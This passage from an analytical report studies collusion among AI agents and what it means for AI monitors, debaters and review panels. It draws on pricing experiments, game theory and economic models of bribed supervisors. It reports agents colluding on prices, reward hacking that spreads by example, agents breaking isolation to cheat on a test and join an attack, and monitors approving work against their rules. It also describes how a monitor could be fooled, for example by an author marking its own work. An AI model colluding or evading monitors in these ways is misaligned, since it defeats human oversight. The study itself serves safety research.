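The figures for larger groups understate how far prices were from competitive, because Keppo and colleagues compare every group's prices with the competitive price for two sellers. Under their demand formula, the competitive price is about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Prices were 46% above the competitive price with three sellers, 23% above it with four and 15% above it with five, so adding sellers beyond three still reduced collusion.

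Surprisingly, three agents charged higher prices than two did. One reason may be that the price that maximises joint profit is $2.00 with three sellers and $1.92 with two. The three agents settled on exactly $2.00, perhaps partly because a round number is a good focal point.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison that adjusts the market so that the competitive and monopoly prices stay about the same when a third seller joins. The agents used a smaller DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. On the usual scale, where 0% is competitive profit and 100% is monopoly profit, two agents reached 44% and three reached 15%. When the prompt told them to collude, three did about as well as two (64% and 61%). The third agent may therefore have interfered more with finding a joint plan than with keeping to one, though the margins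 of error are wide.

Models of different sizes also colluded. A 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter model took 458 rounds to settle, compared with 195 for two equal models, but reached nearly the same price. In the sample run, the larger model kept its price fairly steady and the smaller one gradually followed. This result is weak evidence about diversity in general, since both models came from the same family.

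Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, running each five times. Prices were 57% above the competitive level for two patient agents, 36% with a short-sighted partner and 42% when one agent couldn't see its rival's prices. Although prices were lower when the agents differed, profits suggest that these differences strengthened collusion. The two patient agents charged $2.31, so far above the monopoly price that they lost many of their customers. If both sellers in each pair had charged the pair's average price, the profit gain would have been about 14% for the patient pair, 96% with a short-sighted partner and 83% with missing price data.

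### Are the agents making threats?

The agents often wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war, which suggests that the threat of retaliation kept prices high. But Keppo and colleagues stress that their experiments don't show how the agents arrive at their prices.

Fish and colleagues tested whether statements about price wars in an agent's plans affect its prices. They reset the simulation to an earlier round and replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then raised its price by about 5% of the monopoly markup. A sentence recommending undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. Statements about price wars can therefore influence prices, though only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned them.

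The agents also tended to follow each other's price changes, which Fish and colleagues consider consistent with rewards and punishments. Under the prompt that led to higher prices, for each dollar its rival cut, an agent cut its own price by about 10 cents on average in the next round. If the rival kept its price low, the total cut would eventually grow to about 20 cents per dollar.

This response is too mild to deter undercutting. If both sellers charge $1.80 and one permanently cuts its price to $1.65, the seller that cut its price earns about 7% more profit even after the other has fully responded. The agents may well punish large cuts more severely than this average suggests. Forcing one agent to make a large cut, as Frick did with SAC, would test this more directly.

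GPT-5-mini's behaviour also doesn't look like careful calculation. Two short-sighted agents should each charge $1.47, but they charged about $1.05, barely above the $1 cost. The model seems to have treated a discount factor of 0 as a cue to price aggressively.

Reading an agent's reasoning may not reveal whether it is colluding. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted the 7-billion-parameter model's internal activations while it wrote. The profit gain ranged from 1% to 78%, depending on the adjustment. When the same model judged the written reasoning, its average estimate of the chance of collusion stayed between 32% and 34%. Six other models that scored the reasoning were no better at detecting the change.

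### Noise and mistaken moves

The same researchers added random noise of up to 15%, 35% or 50% to each seller's demand. The profit gain was 48%, 45% and 46%, compared with 44% without noise. These results don't contradict Green and Porter's theory, because the agents still saw each other's prices and could recognise a price cut however much demand varied.

Hiding rivals' prices may matter more. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market in which the cheaper seller makes every sale. Agents that saw the full price history and chose one price per round could keep prices high. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents instead saw a summary of their own past profits and chose probabilities for different prices every 25 rounds. But the two set-ups differed in several ways, so hidden prices may not be the main cause.

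In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) tested noise in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the example in this report. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies, turned these into programs, and had the programs play 1,000 rounds against each other. In the noisy version, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

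Without noise, strategies written without instructions to be aggressive or cooperative earned nearly the full 3 points per round against each other. With noise, GPT-4o's strategies earned 2.55 and Claude's 2.31. Two players that always tried to cooperate would average 2.89 at this noise level, and two tit-for-tat players 2.25. The models' strategies therefore kept most, but not all, of the gains from cooperation.

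This is roughly consistent with theory. A signal that is wrong 10% of the time is still very informative, so patient agents should be able to keep cooperating. The experiment doesn't show what would happen at the much higher noise levels where cooperation should fail in theory.

### Longer memories can reduce cooperation

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that a longer record of past rounds often makes cooperation harder. In theory it shouldn't if agents see every move correctly, since they can ignore the older rounds. Seven open-weight models played copies of themselves in four games for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round each time. The agents could see between 0 and 80 past rounds.

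In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, the models cooperated less when they saw more past rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw two past rounds, but 21% when it saw 80. In the other ten, the models cooperated at least 95% of the time however many rounds they saw.

The researchers attribute the decline in cooperation to single defections that stay in view for many rounds and keep provoking retaliation. When they replaced the record of play with an invented one in which everyone cooperated, cooperation largely recovered, so the length of the prompt was not the main problem. The decline was often smaller when the models answered without reasoning step by step.

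They also trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose by between 15 and 79 percentage points, depending on the game. This may not show that looking ahead helped, because 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

Removing memory altogether usually led to defection, which supports Drexler's advice to use systems that carry no memory between problems. But many models cooperated most when they could see only a few rounds, so a developer who shortens a long record instead of removing it could make collusion more likely. A long record doesn't reliably prevent collusion either, since Fish and colleagues' agents saw 100 rounds and still kept prices high.

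Repetition also has mixed effects on cooperation. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) reports that language models mostly cooperated less in repeated games than in single rounds, but Tewolde and colleagues found that repetition greatly increased cooperation.

### Telling agents that someone is watching

A developer could also warn agents that it is checking for collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports how such warnings affected pairs of the 7-billion-parameter model. The margins of error are 95% confidence intervals.

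| Added to the prompt | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| No warning | 44% ± 14 |
| The government is monitoring your behaviour | 28% ± 18 |
| The government is monitoring your thoughts | 44% ± 23 |
| The government is monitoring both | 28% ± 15 |

Warnings about behaviour may have helped somewhat, but the differences could be due to chance. One warning seemed to backfire. When the prompt also hinted that cooperating with the competitor was profitable, the profit gain was 62% if agents were told that the government was monitoring their thoughts and 32% if they weren't. Actual fines, set by another copy of the model, made little difference. The profit gain was 39% with fines and 44% without.

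Direct instructions not to collude had very different effects on different models. The 7-billion-parameter model raised its average price from $1.67 to $1.90 and earned less. GPT-5.4, which had a profit gain of 20% by default, priced almost exactly at the competitive level. GPT-5-mini went further and charged close to cost in most versions. More capable models may just be better at following this instruction. That would help a developer whose AI reviewers collude out of habit, but it is less reassuring if the reviewers have goals that conflict with the instruction.

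### What researchers have yet to test

No published experiment with current language models seems to vary the number of available actions step by step. The pricing agents that chose a single price colluded even though they could pick from a very wide range, so a large action space doesn't by itself prevent collusion. But sellers can collude without setting identical prices, so these results are weak evidence about tasks where agents must choose the same item from a long list of unrelated options.

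No experiment seems to test how current models behave as signals about a partner's moves become steadily less reliable, either. Researchers could do this in the same pricing market by hiding rivals' prices and gradually adding noise to each agent's sales. If collusion depends on detecting and punishing price cuts, prices should fall as the noise increases. If prices stay high, the agents are probably relying on shared habits instead.

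## What if the agents are copies, or already want the same thing?

Noise, fast reactions and a known last round all make it harder to punish an agent that breaks a joint plan. None of them matters if no agent would gain by breaking the plan.

Suppose two AI reviewers both want a hidden flaw to get into a product, and neither cares about its own score. In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, this is roughly as if each valued the total of both payoffs. If the partner passes faulty work, doing the same raises the total from 5 to 6. If the partner reports it, passing the partner's work still raises the total from 2 to 5. Both therefore do best by cooperating, even in a single round where neither learns what the other did.

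A partly shared aim also helps. If each reviewer gives its partner's payoff a weight w relative to its own, then cooperating with a cooperative partner yields 3 + 3w, while defecting yields 5. Neither reviewer gains by defecting if w is at least 2/3. At w = 0.2, defecting still yields more in the short run, but permanent retaliation can deter it at a discount factor of about 0.37, compared with 0.5 when w = 0.

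Agents with a shared aim still face the selection problem, because they have to let the same flaws through. They also have to recognise each other, since a reviewer that mistakes an honest partner for an ally may get reported.

Copies of a model don't automatically share a goal. If each copy wants a high score for itself, they compete even though their goals sound identical, because when only one copy reports, one score rises and the other falls. Whether they cooperate in a single round then depends on how they reason about each other.

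### Is a copy's choice evidence about the other's?

If the other agent has probability r of making the same choice as this one, whichever choice this one makes, much as the bandit algorithms' choices often matched, then cooperating earns 3r on average and defecting earns 5 − 4r. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when r is at least 5/7, or about 71%.

This calculation follows evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's own choice as evidence about the rest of the world. Causal decision theory rejects the calculation because the agent's choice doesn't affect the probability p that its copy cooperates. Defecting earns more whatever p is (4p + 1 against 3p, as in Qwen3-8B's single-round calculation). On this view, cooperating to get good news about the copy is like skipping a medical test to avoid bad news, which doesn't make the patient any healthier. Evidential theorists can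 reply that two copies who follow their theory get 3 each, while two who follow causal decision theory get 1 each.

Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, when Steven Brams and David Lewis pointed out that the game closely resembles Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, a player can take either a closed box alone or the box and a small, visible prize. A reliable predictor has put a large prize in the box only if it predicted that the player would leave the small prize behind.

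Agents that usually match don't necessarily satisfy the 5/7 condition. Suppose 90% of agents defect, each for its own reasons. Two agents will then match 82% of the time, but an agent that cooperates has only a 10% chance that its partner cooperates too. Its expected payoff is 0.3 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. To satisfy the condition, the matching has to come from a link between the two agents' decisions.

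The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed such a link in 1983 and called it superrationality. He argued that perfectly rational players in a symmetric game face the same problem and so must reach the same answer. They can rule out every outcome in which their choices differ, and should pick the best remaining one, which is mutual cooperation.

Superrational agents can tolerate random errors in carrying out a decision. If errors reverse 10% of moves, two agents that mean to cooperate still average the payoff of 2.89 mentioned earlier, against 1.29 for two that mean to defect. Differences in how they reach the decision do more damage. Suppose two copies read different material, and each independently has a 10% chance of reversing the conclusion they would otherwise share. If both conclusions were initially equally likely, the copies match 82% of the time. If the chance is 20%, they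 match only 68% of the time, and evidential reasoning favors defecting. Giving copies different instructions and context might therefore prevent this kind of cooperation, if the differences affect the decision.

### Telling language models how similar they are

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models in a one-round prisoner's dilemma and gave each model a score from 0% to 100% for how similar it was to its partner. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 3. If the score is the probability that both players make the same choice, evidential reasoning favours cooperation at 75% or above.

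Without a score, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected at a score of 0% but switched to always cooperating once it reached somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, and tended to treat its partner as a separate decision-maker, as causal decision theory recommends. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at higher scores.

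Some models cooperated even when the probability r that their partner would match their choice was below 75%, possibly because they assumed that a partner who didn't match them would defect. Under that assumption, cooperating earns 2r on average and defecting always earns 1, so the threshold for cooperating falls to 50%.

Only two of the five models tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, mostly ignored similarity scores that supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. So an unfounded claim of similarity may be enough to make some models cooperate. Cooperation became much harder with more than two players, which is somewhat reassuring for panels.

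Kundu and colleagues also cite an evaluation by Anthropic in which more capable models favoured evidential decision theory more. If that trend continues, using each pair of reviewers only once will offer less protection when the reviewers know they are copies.

### Programs that read each other

Agents that can inspect each other's code don't have to treat their choices as evidence. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considered players who each submit a program to play one round for them, where each program can read the other's text. Suppose both players submit the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect". Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, that player gets at most 1, because the other program defects. Even a causal decision theorist can accept this reasoning, since the choice of program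 affects what the other program does.

The rule is fragile, because one extra space in either program's code makes them defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, developed programs that cooperate if they find a proof that the other will, so their code need not be identical. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When two such programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. The chain ends after about 1/ε steps on average, when a simulated program cooperates outright. Every program above it then copies that move.

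Reading each other's code helps agents much less with selecting an equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that a folk theorem also holds for programs playing a single round, so there are again many possible equilibria. Players who write their programs separately may aim for different outcomes. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) points out that earlier research focused on the equilibria and not on how players might fail to coordinate on one.

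Real agents see much less of each other than their full code. For example, an agent that knows its partner only from a set of test questions can't rule out that the partner behaves differently on everything else. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that if each agent can always change its behaviour without changing what the other sees, the only equilibrium outcomes (without randomising) are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. In the paper's experiments, agents cooperated more when they could see more of each other.

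### Cooperating with whoever seems similar

Agents can cooperate by seeing a single noisy number instead of the code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), each agent sees a measure of how much the two agents' policies differ and cooperates if the measure is no higher than its own threshold. The measure is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error, drawn separately for each agent.

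Suppose each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner gets 0. The error in the difference they observe is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If both agents set their thresholds at 1, they always cooperate. If one agent lowers its threshold to 0.9, it will defect 20% of the time, but its partner will see a larger difference and defect 10% of the time. The first agent's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9, so it has no reason to make the change. If a lone defector got 5, as in the usual example, the same change would raise the agent's average to 3.08, and the arrangement would fail because the agent would gain by lowering its threshold.

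More noise doesn't necessarily prevent cooperation. If the errors double in size, the agents can double their thresholds and cooperate as before. But full cooperation is impossible if errors can be arbitrarily large, as under a normal distribution. An agent could then be sure to cooperate only by ignoring the measure, and its partner could exploit that. If errors are normally distributed and the payoffs are 2 for mutual cooperation and 3 for a lone defector, each agent cooperates at most half the time in equilibrium.

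Agents may also fail to find these equilibria. Neural networks generally ended up defecting when Oesterheld and colleagues trained them against each other from a random start. When the researchers first trained each network to cooperate with copies of itself and to defect against random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs reached partial cooperation. Payoffs across all 28 pairs averaged 56% of the way from mutual defection to full cooperation.

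### Would capable systems always find a way?

The best-known objection to Drexler's proposal applies even if the systems aren't copies. In the online discussion of the proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, restated what he called the standard argument. He argued that if 20 systems far more intelligent than people would all do better by cooperating, they will find a way to do it, perhaps one that no person has thought of. For example, each could simulate a range of possible partners and cooperate if enough of those partners would too.

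Yudkowsky added that the systems wouldn't need similar goals, as long as their goals weren't exact opposites. Two systems that each want to control everything would rather toss a coin for control than let people switch them both off. In his view, people couldn't join the alliance because they couldn't predict the systems well enough.

Drexler replied that he only needs some arrangement of AI systems that doesn't collude, so the objection has to hold for every possible arrangement to refute him. Yudkowsky accepted that non-colluding sets of systems could exist, but doubted that developers could find them in time with current training methods. He also thought that weaker systems might well fail to cooperate, but asked how they would protect anyone from stronger ones built soon afterwards. Drexler answered that the weaker systems could help people build defences in advance.

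Drexler is right about the logic, but a developer needs to know which arrangements are safe, not just that one exists. Yudkowsky's argument is also incomplete, because systems that would all gain from cooperating may still defect if they can't predict or verify what the others will do. Intelligence alone doesn't give them that information. His argument is strongest for copies and for systems that can inspect one another.

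Another participant in the discussion thought copies were reasonably likely to collude and that nobody knew how to prevent it. Drexler agreed that copies need special care. He suggested treating several copies as a single source of information, restricting communication between them and denying them a shared clock. He also proposed rerunning a copy from a saved state many times to see whether it behaves differently when the circumstances change.

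### Shared mistakes

AI overseers can fail together without cooperating at all. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the mistakes of 130 language models. Raw agreement would be misleading here, since two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The simplest measure they discuss corrects for this:

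similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5. Both would be wrong on 5.5% of questions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. When one model made a mistake, the other would also be wrong 55% of the time instead of 10%. Goel and colleagues' main measure also accounts for whether the models give the same wrong answer and how confident they are.

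More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, and the link remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy. This correlation doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher marks. The judges were open-weight models from 2024 that marked answers to exam-style questions, so the size of the effect may differ for current systems that review long pieces of work.

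These shared mistakes can happen without threats, a shared aim, imitation or communication, so measures that disrupt enforcement can't prevent them. Using overseers with different blind spots would help.

### Cheating that spreads by example

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests. In most of the 17 experiments, the agents were copies of the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

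When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the rejected cheats in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw six neighbours' work, without labels showing whether it had been accepted or rejected. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Part of this gap could come from differences between the problems, which may have made cheating more tempting in some networks. The experiments with planted records are better evidence that seeing cheating makes agents cheat more.

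The cheating needed a shared record and an example to imitate in order to spread, but no threats or joint plan. Each agent was trying to get its own code accepted. Seeing an example of cheating showed agents how to do it and may also have suggested that it was permitted. Telling lone agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat without any example.

The results varied a lot between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in the networks at 12% after three rounds instead of 30%.

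Agents in the same group can also respond differently. The technology site tbreak describes an experiment from September 2026 in which a method of faking proofs spread through a group of 100 research agents. About 24% of them objected by checking the fake proofs, warning others or filing complaints. They couldn't stop the cheating because they had no way to enforce the rules.

### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

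In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two staff members of the evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and helped one another cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack.

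An open channel was essential to cooperation on this scale. The agents also had compatible aims, because each was trying to pass its own test and could share a method of cheating without losing anything. Most of the activity came from a single internal model, so many of the agents were copies. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked so they could trick it. The summary doesn't mention threats or punishments.

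Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others, which is harder to explain by individual self-interest. They may have adopted the group's success as their own aim, or they may only have followed requests from other agents. The published summary doesn't contain enough information to tell which.

It is also unclear how much the agents influenced one another. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. So the agents that joined were probably more willing to cheat than average. Even so, the incident weakens the case for any safety plan that relies on limiting communication, because the agents found a channel their developer had not meant them to have.

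## What follows for AI monitors, debaters and panels of overseers?

An AI system that writes software can produce an enormous number of different programs, but the monitor that reviews them can usually only approve a change or report it. An agreement to approve everything therefore takes little coordination, unless the monitor also has to report some faults to look honest.

Noise doesn't protect the developer much either, because the AI that wrote a change learns the monitor's verdict when the change goes live or is sent back. A developer can rule out return favours by never letting the two systems swap roles and by giving the monitor no memory of past cases, but neither measure prevents collusion based on a shared goal.

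### Approving work without the evidence

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) designed a game in which two language-model agents check each other's work under a rule they can't satisfy. Across ten models, the agents broke the rule together at some point in 94% of runs. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) describes the game and uses a version of it to test what ends this behaviour.

In each episode, each agent tests a short program and decides whether it has a bug. The agents then send each other two messages of at most 200 characters and accept or reject each other's work. An agent may accept its partner's work only on the basis of the complete log, but the logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, too long to send, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject everything.

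The rewards favour accepting. Both agents earn 10 points for each accurate verdict on whether the work was correct. If both did their work correctly, each earns 20 points when both accept, 10 when only one accepts, and nothing when both reject. Their rewards are always equal, so neither can gain at the other's expense, and they have nothing to enforce.

Cahyono let pairs of agents play until both had accepted in two episodes, saved 15 such histories for each of three models, and continued each history under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the next four or five episodes.

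| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Both memories wiped, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
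| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never accepted together. So the reward started joint acceptance, but the agents' memories kept it going. Wiping both agents' memories ended it only if the reward also stopped.

Removing part of the memory was less reliable. GPT-6-Luna stopped when it lost its past chats, while DeepSeek carried on almost unchanged whichever part Cahyono removed. In a small test with five GPT-6-Luna histories, pairs that remembered only the last two episodes stopped at once. But in the prisoner's dilemma experiments described earlier, many models cooperated most with a short record, so a developer can't assume that shortening memory always has the same effect.

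Cahyono also replaced one agent with a fresh copy. After the reward had stopped, the newcomer always rejected, but the remaining agent still accepted in 73% (GPT-6-Luna), 99% (DeepSeek) and 56% (Gemini) of its verdicts. When the reward continued, GPT-6-Luna pairs with one experienced agent accepted together twice within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 for entirely fresh pairs. Gemini pairs did so in 13 of 15 and 4 of 15 runs, respectively. When the newcomer was a different model, the pair still did so in 69 of 90 runs.

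Removing the character limit was the most reliable fix. The agents could then send complete logs, and they accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

These results may overstate how persistent the behaviour is, because Cahyono continued only the pairs that had started accepting within ten episodes. On database tasks, telling GPT-6-Luna pairs that the reward had stopped almost ended the behaviour, but this result comes from only five histories.

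### Is that collusion?

The agents broke their instructions together, and a few pairs (five of the 15 Gemini pairs and four of the DeepSeek pairs) agreed in their messages to do so. This fits the broad definition of AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, but not the game-theoretic definition that Chassang and Ortner describe, because the agents didn't need rewards and punishments to keep each other cooperating.

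A reviewer can also have good reasons to accept a summary when the full log can't arrive. If it rejects everything, the developer doesn't learn which programs have bugs. GPT-6-Luna's agents also did not hide what they were doing. When an auditor asked whether the complete log had arrived, they truthfully said no all 60 times, although the partner lost 10 points each time. And when the partner admitted that some tests had failed and asked for a favour, they accepted only 2 of 27 pieces of wrong work.

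Cahyono treats the initial acceptance as a reasonable adaptation and its persistence as the problem. This seems right, but the persistence looks more like a learned belief that summaries are good enough than loyalty to a partner. If the agents had been trading favours, they should have stopped accepting when a newcomer kept rejecting their work. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini became somewhat stricter, but DeepSeek hardly changed.

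A monitor with this belief is still dangerous, because an author could deceive it with a false summary, but it needs a different remedy than a pact does. Giving the monitor a rule it can follow would remove the need for the belief, which would remain even if the author and monitor were unfamiliar with each other.

### Supervisors who take bribes

Economists have long studied supervisors who might side with the people they watch. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) considers an employer, a worker who makes parts, and an inspector who checks a sample. The employer sees how many parts arrive but not how good they are. If the employer can observe every payment, it can pay the inspector a fixed wage, which gives the inspector no reason to lie.

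But if the worker and inspector can secretly pay each other, they can choose whichever report brings them the larger combined payment and split the proceeds. In Tirole's example, this makes the report worthless at any price. A bonus for finding faults doesn't fix this, because a bonus bigger than the worker's penalty would lead the pair to report faults that don't exist. The inspector becomes useful again if the employer later learns something about quality and can base the inspector's pay on it.

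An AI agent could bribe another without money, for example by offering it a lenient review next week. Tirole concludes that long relationships help supervisors and workers form coalitions, which may explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants around. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, also list staff rotation among the measures that could inspire AI developers. But rotation addresses favours between particular partners, and Cahyono's agents carried their behaviour over to new partners.

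### Testing the monitor

A monitor can also collude by not inspecting. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this from misreporting what an inspection found. An AI monitor that colludes by skimming the code doesn't learn what is wrong with it, so its reasoning won't show that it knew of a problem.

*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) proposes a way to catch both kinds of failure. For example, a restaurant owner hires someone to check the till each night but has no time to repeat the check, so she sometimes secretly removes money. On those nights she pays the checker only for reporting a mismatch, and on other nights only for reporting that there is no mismatch.

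Suppose a developer adds a fault to 10% of code changes. The monitor earns 10 points for reporting an added fault and 1.11 for approving an unaltered change. Always reporting earns an average of 0.1 × 10 = 1 point per change, and always approving earns 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1. Reading the code earns about 2, so it is the better choice as long as the effort is equivalent to losing less than 1 point. The developer also has to check whether a fault reported in an unaltered change is real before withholding points, or the monitor will learn to ignore real faults.

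Rahman shows that a developer can usually keep a monitor honest if the agents it watches have enough possible actions, even when the monitor observes only a single yes-or-no signal. This works because the developer can use unpredictable combinations of those actions as tests.

Rahman acknowledges that the scheme doesn't rule out collusion. In another version, the employer secretly tells a worker to be lazy and pays the monitor for noticing. This fails if the worker tells the monitor about the instruction. The developer can avoid this problem by adding faults after the author has finished. But an author could mark its genuine work in a way only the monitor recognises. The monitor could then report every fault the developer added and let the author's own faults through.

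### Making the monitor's incentives uncertain

A developer can also make it hard for the author to know how large a bribe the monitor would accept. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) studies an agent that can commit a crime and pay a monitor to destroy the evidence. The monitor loses its wage if the employer finds out.

Suppose the crime is worth 10 to the agent, the agent loses 20 if reported, and the employer discovers a false report half the time. A monitor with a wage of 20 would lose 10 on average by filing a false report, so it won't take a bribe below 10, and the crime is no longer worth committing. The employer pays 20 to every monitor.

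Now suppose that half the monitors get 20 and half get nothing, and the agent can't tell which kind it faces. It has two sensible options:

- A bribe of 10 works on every monitor but uses up everything the agent gains.
- A tiny bribe works only on the unpaid monitors. The agent then has a 50% chance of losing 20, which also cancels its gain.

Crime is still unprofitable, but the average wage has fallen from 20 to 10. The best possible spread of wages lowers the average to about 6.1.

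Giving monitors different amounts to lose can backfire if they already differ in how reluctant they are to lie. Suppose each monitor has a private cost of lying between 0 and 20, and the chance that this cost is below x is (x/20)². If every monitor also expects to lose 5 in wages, a bribe of 14 works on those with a private cost below 9, or 20% of them. If half the monitors expect to lose nothing and half expect to lose 10, the same bribe works on 49% of the first half and 4% of the second, or 26.5% overall. The overall share rises because the increase among monitors with no wages to lose is larger than the decrease among the others.

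A developer can't tell which situation it is in by counting reports, because a fall in reports could mean fewer crimes or more bribes. Ortner and Chassang suggest comparing monitors whose wages differ while the agents' behaviour stays the same. If a small shift towards some set of wages would raise the number of reports from these monitors, the same shift would also reduce crime.

The scheme relies on monitors being unable to prove their wages. Two AI agents that can show each other their instructions could remove the uncertainty, so the developer would have to keep information about wages out of anything the monitor can share.

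### Why debaters cannot both gain from the score

Debaters have a vast choice of arguments, and each question may be new, but each debater sees everything the other says, so they could detect a broken pact immediately. The main obstacle to a pact is the win-or-lose scoring. If the judge divides one point between them and each can secure 0.5 on average by arguing as well as it can, a pact that gives one debater 0.6 leaves the other with only 0.4, so the other has good reason to refuse.

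Repeating the debate doesn't help, because two debaters that take turns winning still average 0.5. A deal might look possible if one debater is less patient than the other. Suppose debater A's discount factor is 0.5 and debater B's is 0.9. If B lets A win today and A lets B win the next two debates, A gains 0.5 now and gives up the equivalent of 0.375 today, while B gives up 0.5 now and gains the equivalent of 0.855.

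But after winning, A has no reason to keep its promise, because it can earn more by going back to honest argument. Every such trade has this problem. To keep both debaters in the deal at every stage, the gains they promise each other would have to grow without limit.

Collusion therefore needs a reward from outside the score. Suppose a debater gets 0.8 if it attacks while its opponent holds back, and both get 0.5 if they make the same choice. Now suppose each gets an extra benefit g if both hold back, because the judge doesn't learn something they want to hide. If g is more than 0.3, neither gains by attacking while the other holds back, even in a single debate. If g is 0.1, holding back together earns each 0.6 and attacking alone earns 0.8, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the debates repeat, the threat of retaliation can still keep both from attacking when the discount factor is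 at least (0.8 − 0.6)/(0.8 − 0.5) ≈ 0.67.

Effort has a similar effect. If attacking lowers a debater's payoff by 0.1, both can avoid that loss by holding back, and the threshold is again 0.67. A developer who penalizes long arguments may therefore give debaters a reason to collude. Using each pair for only one debate removes the threat of retaliation, but debaters with a large outside benefit can still collude.

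Copies that care about each other's scores are a harder case. The two debaters' scores add up to 1 whatever happens, so a debater that values its opponent's score as much as its own gains nothing by winning, and even a tiny outside benefit could lead it to hold back.

Some forms of debate deliberately give up the protection of constant-sum payoffs. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform? (2025)* proposes a collaborative version in which both debaters aim to give the judge missing information. This might reduce misleading arguments, but it relies on the debaters sharing the developer's goals.

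### What happened when one model debated itself

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one Gemini model to play both sides of a debate, in which a solver answered a maths question and a critic argued that the answer was wrong. A weaker model judged each debate eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

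The solver and critic shared all their weights, but training didn't make them lenient towards each other. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when it trained without a critic and 77.3% when it trained on the correct answers. Without a critic, accuracy also declined as the solver learned to fool the judge.

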